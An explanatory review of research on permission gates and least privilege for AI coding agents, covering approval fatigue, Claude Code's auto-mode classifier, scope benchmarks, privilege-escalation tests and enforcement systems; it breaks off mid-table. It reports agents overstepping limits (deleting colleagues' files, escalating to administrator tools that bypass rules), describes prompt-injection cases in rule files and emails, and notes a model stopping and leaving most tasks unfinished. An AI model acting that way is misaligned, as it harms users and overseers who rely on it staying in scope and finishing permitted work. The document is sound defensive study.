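### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate could result from either careful or careless review, though people often cite it as evidence that users click through prompts without reading them.

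Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and the user would object to 70 of them. A perfect reviewer approves 930, or 93%. A reviewer who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but catches only about five of the bad ones. If the user would object to only ten requests, a reviewer who approves 93% is refusing at least 60 harmless actions. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many of the approved actions the user would have objected to.

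By August 2026, users were approving 97% of the individual actions Claude Code asked permission to take, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39% of the plans it presents, and the article takes the difference as a sign that people approve individual actions reflexively. That may be right, but a user can also reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so even people who read everything carefully would probably reject more plans than commands.

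An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

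*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares two hypothetical permission gates for the same agent. One sends the reviewer five requests, and the other sends hundreds. The second may produce the worse outcome, because after three hundred routine requests a fatigued reviewer approves a harmful one without reading it.

People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and refused only about 6% of the actions the task required.

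Their decisions varied widely between actions. While 88.2% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Yan counts both as overreach because neither was part of the task. But someone about to catch a flight might welcome the call, so some of the approvals for it were probably not mistakes.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, while prompts for coding agents often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). *When a Permitted Action Completes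 a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the proposed action may not contain the information a reviewer needs.

Developers also review some requests more closely than others, which an overall approval rate hides. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. While 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review its approval requests less closely. If so, judging by their approval rate would understate how much they supervise the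 agent.

People have an advantage over any model because the user may know a constraint that she never wrote down. A permission prompt could remind her what the credentials file contains, and she could refuse, but only if the prompt names the file and she reads it.

### The two stages of auto mode

Anthropic built auto mode for users who would otherwise turn prompts off. The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where it reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on actions from its own employees' sessions:

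| | False blocks (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 overeager actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false blocks at the price of more misses.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward. It leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

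A false-block rate of 0.4% can mean that most refusals are wrong, because authorized actions are much more common than out-of-scope ones. If ten actions in 10,000 were out of scope, the classifier would catch about eight of them and block about 40 authorized ones. Most false blocks do little damage, since the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the work.

The classifier in this version reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps hostile text in files and web pages from reaching it. But it also hides useful evidence from the classifier. If an agent looks up who owns a computing job and then cancels the job by number, the classifier sees the number but not the owner.

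In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not mentioned a force push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix these errors by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

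Requests that leave the scope open are harder still. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for work on software systems. The gate missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because 36.8% of actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

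The researchers chose requests on which a gate was likely to fail, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%. The results do show that the miss rate depends heavily on how much the user leaves unsaid. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

### Auto mode as the default

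On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, and later extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan. The company argued, mainly from two comparisons, that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

In the first test, Anthropic ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, compared with 13.6% for the testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so the results are weaker evidence about actions that are harmless unless the user has an unstated objection to them.

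The second comparison covered real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm it contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

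This doesn't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual approval sessions, for example, harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The case for the default is stronger if the alternative is no review. According to the same article, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In those sessions, a gate that misses 17% of overeager actions, or even half of them, is an improvement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

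The programmer Simon Willison accepted that a classifier is better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. His main worry is hidden instructions from attackers, but removing access would also protect against an agent's own mistakes.

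### Three checkers and 143 out-of-scope actions

One experiment on model gates separates errors of judgment from errors caused by unstated rules. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 AmPermBench requests. Each product has a separate model, the permission checker, that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The benchmark defines which objects the agent may change in each task, and the researchers counted actions on anything else as out of scope.

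They recorded these approval rates:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 63% (33 of 52) |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 90% (104 of 116) |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 69% (34 of 49) |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant, so the experiment is not good evidence that the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart. The checkers can't be ranked by comparing rows, because each checker judged a different agent's actions.

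How often an agent proposed an out-of-scope action in the first place depended on how precisely the request named its target. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one such proposal, with 32 requests in each group:

| How the request identifies the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Through one ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| Through a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
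| Through a range, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

Agents almost never overstepped when the request named its target, but they often did when they had to infer the target from one or more tickets (records of requested work). This agrees with the earlier finding that ambiguity about the target causes the most damage. However, a range of tickets also covers more work than a single ticket, so the table doesn't separate the effect of clarity from that of goal breadth, and it gives the goal-breadth view some support too.

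Yang and colleagues then looked for the rules that made the 143 actions out of scope. For 132 of the actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. When the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, the checker approved the deletion.

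Switching to a stronger model from the same vendor did not help much. When the researchers retested the same actions, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the same change increased false blocks from 23 to 134.

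More information about the targets didn't reduce misses either. When nine models took the same test, the overall miss rate was 58% with the usual information, 62% when the models could also read tool outputs, and 59% when they were also told each object's current owner and status. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a model if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

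Writing the missing rules into the request did help. For the clean-up task, the added sentence permits the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belong to a particular user and component. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again, with and without such a sentence:

| Product | Misses without the rule | Misses with the rule | False blocks without the rule | False blocks with the rule |
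|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the original approval rates because the checkers do not always give the same answer. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The rule's effect on Codex and Qwen Code is much larger than that variation. With the rule, Claude Code's checker missed only two actions, a fifth of its lowest count without it.

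Misses and false blocks both fell. Making a gate stricter normally reduces misses but increases false blocks, as with the two stages of auto mode. A written rule gives the checker a reason both to block actions on colleagues' files and to approve actions on the user's own.

Information about the targets became useful once the rules were explicit. In the common test, the rules alone reduced the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs reduced it to 2%, and adding owners and status reduced it to 1%. The effect was largest for canceling jobs by number, where misses fell from 60% to 4% when the checker could read the outputs that showed whose job it was. Hiding tool outputs from auto mode's classifier protects it from planted instructions, but also removes information that would reduce its misses.

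Other errors remained because Codex's checker bases its decisions on both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with written rules, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the change was small or reversible.

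Finally, the three agents attempted all 128 tasks again with the rules in the request. They proposed no out-of-scope actions in these 384 runs. Stating the rules had already corrected the checkers' decisions, and now it also kept the agents in scope, so the checkers had no violations to catch. Without the rules, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

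These results come from one benchmark whose requests are deliberately ambiguous in scope. The researchers also derived each rule from the answer key, so every rule was complete and correct. A real user might forget the component or name the wrong environment, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then. The high miss rates also depend partly on how a miss is defined. A careful stranger who read only the original request would have approved many of these actions too, or first asked whose files the user meant.

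### Missing facts and missing permissions

Better evidence can improve a gate considerably when the constraint is obvious. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called Caper that runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the workspace, with no network access, and reports the effects to a model. If the model approves, the changes become permanent. Otherwise, Caper restores the previous state and gives the agent the reason.

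The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a routine-looking command deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but harmless code behind it. Given only the text of the conversation, Caper's model blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Given a report of the command's observed effects, those rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. Caper can't undo effects outside the workspace, such as an email already sent, so it blocks network access during a command's trial run.

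A model knows without being told that a build command shouldn't erase the source code, so it can usually recognize the problem from the command's effect alone. In the study by Yang and colleagues, an action's effect was often clear, but permission for it was missing.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of missing permission information with 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other, depending on who wrote a document or what the user is allowed to do. Ten models had to decide without a separate gate. When the input left out the deciding fact, the two scenarios looked identical, and the models got both right in only 5.8% of pairs, compared with 49% when the fact was included. A perfect gate would have raised the 49% only to 63%, because a gate can block an unauthorized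 action but can't make an agent carry out an authorized one that it has declined.

A deployer can supply some of the missing rules once for all users. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), Beno, whose company builds a permission gate, tested 23 models on general rules such as one against permanently deleting data. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule's one-sentence definition helped all 23 catch more violations. The best-studied model, Jev 1.14, went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. But a general rule about deletion can't specify that a particular user wants only her own files deleted in a particular task.

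### A gate that has to guess

An agent and a gate that read the same incomplete request are likely to make the same mistake. The gate then fails most often on exactly the actions for which the user needs it. The example with 40 constraints shows how much this matters, if we assume that each miss rate applies equally to all of them:

| Protection | Miss rate | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
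| None | 100% | 18.2% |
| Gate at the checkers' original rates | 54–93% | 10.3–17.0% |
| Gate at auto mode's rate on 52 overeager actions | 17% | 3.3% |
| Gate with the rules written down | 8–26% | 1.6–5.1% |
| Fewer tools and no gate | Not applicable | 3.0% |

A gate can therefore do about as well as removing tools when the request makes the limits fairly clear, but much worse when it doesn't. The row with written rules probably understates their benefit, because the rules would also lead the agent to propose fewer violations.

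People still have to write the rules, and in Yan's study they mostly put off the decisions until the agent acted. One group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when prompted, approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. As a result, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve or reject every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, though, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

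*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope at the beginning of a task, which may be a better time to ask. In the clean-up of experiment files, the agent could ask once whose files to delete instead of prompting separately for each file, and the question would go to the only person who knows the answer.

Such rules can be short. Yang and colleagues covered all 128 tasks with eight sentences, because each sentence describes a class of objects by properties such as owner, environment and component. A user who says the agent may delete only her own files in the development environment has also described a permission. If the storage service can issue a credential with those limits, it can enforce the rule on every request, and no person or model has to judge whether she meant to allow a particular deletion.

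## Working out the smallest set of permissions a task needs

The least privilege an agent needs depends on what it has to do. For an agent that looks after a company's software, the request "Fix this test" requires reading one code repository, editing a few files in it and running the test. "Keep the service healthy" could require restarting a server, adding capacity, undoing the latest release, changing a traffic rule or clearing a full disk. The agent will probably use few of these permissions in any one week, but nobody knows in advance which few, so even the minimum for such a broad goal is large.

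The exposure model's formula for the number of constraints, r + (m − 1)i, shows how much this matters. Under perfect least privilege, r (what the agent can change) equals i (what its goal covers), so the total becomes mi. Suppose the test request covers three things, the service request covers 60, and there are two unstated limits on how to change each thing (m = 2). The table compares perfect least privilege with a shell that can change 145 things:

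| | Constraints with the shell | Constraints with only the necessary permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fix this test (i = 3) | 148 | 6 |
| Keep the service healthy (i = 60) | 205 | 120 |

Restricting permissions removes 96% of the constraints on the narrow job but only 41% of those on the broad one. Narrowing the goal removes 28% if the agent keeps its shell access and 95% if the deployer also cuts the permissions to match. So restricting permissions can't fully replace narrowing the goal, because the goal determines how far the permissions can shrink. When a deployer fits the tools to the task, the action space depends on how broad the goal is. The action-space view may well be right about an agent that has the same tools for every task.

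Even the service agent can be limited to a few permissions at a time, provided that someone or something can decide which ones it needs. If a disk fills up at three in the morning, the agent needs access to that disk for ten minutes, but someone or something must decide then that the disk is the problem. Each such decision turns part of the broad job into a small task that needs few permissions, so it narrows the goal along with the permissions.

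### From a request to a set of permissions

The permissions a single agent needs vary a lot from task to task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses an older kind of GitHub token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. The next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

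A system that works out permissions for each task could handle "fix this test" as follows:

1. It reads the request before the agent starts work.
2. It predicts what the agent will need, such as reading the repository, editing the test and the code it checks, and running one test command.
3. It sets up a sandbox and issues credentials that allow those things and expire with the task.
4. The agent discovers that the bug is in a shared library and asks to edit that too. A person, a rule or a model decides.

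Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the prediction step on 600 synthetic requests from a fictional company with six departments. Each request came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15, such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and compared it on the other 100 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw six examples in its prompt, and with a simple method based on word frequencies:

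| Predictor | Tasks given too much access | Tasks given too little access |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

A task counts in both columns if the predictor granted an unnecessary permission and withheld a necessary one. With only 100 test tasks, the true value of a figure like 21% could plausibly be from 14% to 30%.

The predictors give a confidence for each permission, and the system grants those above a threshold. Noyan tried six sets of thresholds, most of them stricter for riskier permissions. With RoBERTa-large, even the loosest set left 16% of tasks without a permission they needed and gave 41% of tasks more than they needed. No setting met both of the criteria Noyan had chosen beforehand for a usable system: fewer than 10% of tasks missing a permission, and a precision (roughly the share of granted permissions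 that the task needs) of at least 90%.

The same experiment shows how much the minimum depends on the task. Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, giving it only those its department's staff might need reduced risk-weighted access by 27.9%. Adding RoBERTa-large's prediction for each task increased the reduction to 84.4%. That figure slightly overstates the benefit because it includes necessary permissions that the system took away, leaving 23% of tasks without at least one permission they needed. But most of the gain is real, since few tasks need more than a small part of what a department needs. Noyan points out that companies settled for permissions by role because adjusting a person's access for every task takes too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can make the adjustment in well under a second.

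Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and sending web requests. When the system used only the department to set permissions, these rules blocked 31% of legitimate tasks in the data department. All the blocked tasks needed web requests but not uploaded files, yet the department's agents had both permissions. When the system also used the task predictions, the rules blocked nothing.

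Because the predictor reads only the user's request, it doesn't have to keep up with the agent's abilities. But an attacker who can alter the request can still get extra permissions. Coarse permissions are a problem here too. In Noyan's test, the permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and confidential tables, accounted for 34% of the remaining excess access, weighted by risk. Noyan therefore expects finer permissions to help more than a better predictor. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose in *PAuth* that a request should authorize only the specific operations it implies, such as sending $100 to Bob.

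Predicting access to individual files is harder. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks. For each task, a model reads the instruction, examines the environment and writes a policy specifying which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions, and programs check whether the agent can complete the task under the policy and whether an attack would succeed.

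Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required while granting unused or sensitive ones. Making a model stricter or more lenient overall can't correct both errors. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, either too broad or too tight. Splitting the job into two steps did help. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then reviews each entry and removes those that are unjustified or too sensitive. This improved success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

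### Requests for more access

Prediction errors make the fourth step unavoidable, but sending every request to a person would bring back approval fatigue.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme called elastic least privilege, which would handle most requests automatically. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others, up to a limit its owner set in advance. Each borrowed permission uses up points for every minute the agent holds it. The base rate is one point for reading, three for writing and nine for administration. The rate rises if the agent makes many requests or gets close to a forbidden combination, such as access to private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. If the agent runs out of points, it loses all its borrowed permissions until its points refill.

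In the paper's example, an agent repairing a failing build borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 points a minute while it looks for the cause. It then borrows read and write access for six minutes at about 14 points a minute. This uses 93 points in total, while borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. When planning its work, the agent can see how many points each kind of access uses, so it can compare a plan that needs write access with one that doesn't.

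The figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, so they show how the scheme works but not whether real agents would economize. The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can still do harm within those limits, since a private file can leak in seconds. The owner of the service agent would still have to set the borrowing limit high enough for any outage, so a broad goal would still require a high limit.

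### Removing one permission and running the task again

A deployer can also test whether a set of permissions is larger than necessary. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this for rule files, which are instructions in a code repository that tell agents how a project works. An attacker can add instructions to such a file that make the agent ask for access it doesn't need. In their running example, a developer asks for a function to be renamed, and the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. Aletheia, their testing system, proceeds as follows:

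1. A language model lists the permissions that the rule file calls for. Here they are reading the archive, running a file-transfer program and connecting to the outside computer.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all three, and a set of tests checks the renamed function.
3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state, removes one permission, such as the connection, and runs the task again. The agent still sees the instruction to upload, but the sandbox blocks it.
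4. If the function passes the tests both times, the task didn't need the connection.
5. Aletheia puts the connection back and repeats the test for each of the other permissions.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and three of the 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents for each harmless file. But every test used the same model and the same task, renaming a function. That task requires very little access, so almost anything an attacker asks for is clearly unnecessary, and a longer task would be a harder test.

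Removing a permission and rerunning the task can give misleading results in two ways. If the agent can also read the whole folder that contains the archive, removing its permission to read the archive changes nothing, so a successful rerun doesn't show whether the agent needs the archive. Aletheia checks for this overlap. A failed rerun doesn't prove that the agent needed the permission, because agents sometimes fail anyway. If an agent with every permission it needs completes a task in 90% of runs, testing each permission with a single rerun will make about one in ten unnecessary permissions look necessary.

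If a deployer tests each permission separately and removes every one the agent can do without, the agent may no longer be able to do the task. Suppose an agent has two editing tools, either of which can rename the function. It needs one of them, but not both. The deployer could avoid removing both by removing permissions one at a time and testing what is left after each removal. The result would then depend on the order, because the agent would have to keep whichever editing tool the deployer tried to remove second.

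All of this assumes a test that shows when the task is complete. Renaming the function has such a test, but keeping a service healthy is a task that never ends. A permission that the agent didn't use all month may be the one it needs in the next outage. The deployer could stage outages in a copy of the service, but could stage only the kinds that somebody had thought of.

### Tasks with more than one minimum

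The two editing tools are a small example of a common problem, which is that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) counts one set as smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first allows and more. A set is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller set is sufficient.

Xu looked for such tasks in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. Microsoft's table covers Graph, its interface to email, calendars, Teams messages and other company data. Of the tasks built from that table, 29.8–33.3% had more than one minimal set, depending on how the agent signs in. The 33.3% comes from only 24 tasks, while the other two sign-in modes had 450 or more tasks each and gave about 30%. Google's share was lower, at 3.2%, mainly because its permissions are finer. Xu generated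 the tasks from groupings in the tables, for example by taking every operation on one kind of object, so the rates for real agents' work could be quite different.

One of the Google tasks is to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, a database service. Two permissions are each sufficient:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
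| Read-only access to Google's cloud platform | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Both permissions let the agent read the metadata. The BigQuery permission also allows changes that the read-only one doesn't, and the read-only one reaches services that the BigQuery one doesn't. (Xu classified most operations by the type of web request, so some of the 61 counted as changes may not really change anything.) Because neither permission contains the other and Google offers nothing smaller that would do, the principle of least privilege doesn't settle which to use. The choice depends on which harm is worse. A deployer who fears accidental damage should choose the read-only permission, and one who fears leaks should probably choose BigQuery.

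Google could settle the choice by offering a permission that covers only what the two have in common. Until a provider does that, the choice can matter a great deal. An agent that needs to edit a message in a Teams channel can use a permission that allows six operations or one that allows 265, and both are minimal. Microsoft's four-level scale of privilege often doesn't show such differences. For example, it gives the same level to two permissions that each let an app manage access grants, although one reaches 355 parts of the interface and the other reaches 11.

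Xu also gave six leading models lists that mixed minimal sets of permissions with larger ones, and asked them to choose the permission that grants the least additional authority. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as safe on all four of Xu's measures of risk and safer on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

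### When nobody enforces the minimum

Those models had a list of sufficient options and an instruction to choose the smallest. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, described in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, to see what agents do without such help. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, any one of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary tools, and three have more privilege than the task needs. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call.

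In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent tries the advisers' enrollment tool, which is briefly unreachable. It then switches to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrollment rules, without retrying the first tool or trying the other two ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried ordinary tool remained. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models were more likely to use a high-privilege tool after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one as its first step in only five scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Most models were most likely to choose tools that gave administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and least likely to choose tools that affected more people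 than necessary.

The PocketOS agent reacted similarly to an obstacle. But the benchmark makes escalation unusually attractive, because its ordinary tools always fail at first and its powerful ones never do.

### Instructions, labels and training

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models to compare two cheap remedies. One is an instruction to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The other is a label on every tool that gives its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10". As a control, they also tried labels of the same form that gave only a typical response time. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most, were:

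| What the model saw | High-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one | High-privilege tool at any point | Task completed with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The first column of results uses ToolPrivBench's own measure, which overstates how much the labels help. With labels, the model typically tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got an error each time and then used a powerful tool. ToolPrivBench doesn't count that as a violation, although any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second try. For the same reason, the benchmark's headline rates understate how often agents use more privilege than the task needs. Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool too early in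 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

The instruction probably did more because it told the model what to do after an error. Adding labels to the instruction reduced early escalation further on most models. But even with the best combination, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of tasks using only ordinary tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, mostly because it stopped and reported the errors. When it had neither the instruction nor the labels, this left about 80% of the tasks unfinished.

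Training can go further. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models first on examples of careful tool choice and then by trial and error, with a penalty for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability. Ordinary safety training didn't have this effect. Training two other models to refuse harmful requests lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised the other's from 50.4% to 60.7%.

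Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with working tools. For each task, they specified how much authority was sufficient in six respects, including changing data, reading secrets and leaving lasting effects, and the training penalized any excess. In tests on 500 other tasks, the model from the best of three training runs succeeded without a violation 98% of the time, up from 64% before training, and succeeded but used excess authority 0.79% of the time, down from 4.56%. On a smaller test, the models from the other two training runs succeeded without a violation about 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the best model and 62% for the untrained one.

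The trained model also did well on kinds of task it had not seen in training, where nobody had taught it the right amount of authority. Learned restraint is most useful on such tasks, because a deployer who already knows how much authority a task needs can enforce that limit directly. Tu and Tu regard the training as an addition to sandboxes and permission gates. In the exposure model, the training lowers p but leaves n unchanged, since the powerful tools remain available the next time an ordinary one fails.

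## What least privilege costs in usefulness

An agent with exactly the permissions its task needs would lose nothing by having no others. But the methods for finding that set make mistakes. Even Portico, which lets an agent ask for more access as it works, cut task completion from 97% to 87%. Restrictions can reduce an agent's usefulness in five ways:

- The system denies an action that the task requires, so the agent fails.
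- The agent asks for access and waits while a person decides.
- Someone has to write the rules, label the tools and update both when services change.
- The checks take computing time and sometimes extra calls to a model.
- The agent never finds a solution because it couldn't look around, as when hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench made agents worse at solvable tasks.

The last cost is the hardest to measure, because the agent may simply return a worse answer without ever running into a refusal.

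### Four systems that enforce permissions outside the model

Several research systems place a separate program between the agent and its tools, so the agent's model can't overrule a refusal. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules that specify which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. In the May 2026 version, a request to carry out the tasks listed in an email could run as follows:

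1. A model reads the request and writes the first rules, which allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the extra tools. A logic program called an SMT solver finds that these rules permit more than the old ones, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing messages only to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
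4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, commits the agent to a plan before it reads any outside data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a short program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so that a policy can allow or deny each tool call based on the sources of its inputs.

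*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which labels tools by properties such as their sensitivity and whether their output is trustworthy. SEAGENT blocks risky sequences, such as a sensitive change after the agent has read an unverified web page. Unlike the other systems, it allows anything its rules don't cover, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

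These systems prevented most or all of the attacks in their tests, with varying effects on ordinary tasks:

| System | Tests | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
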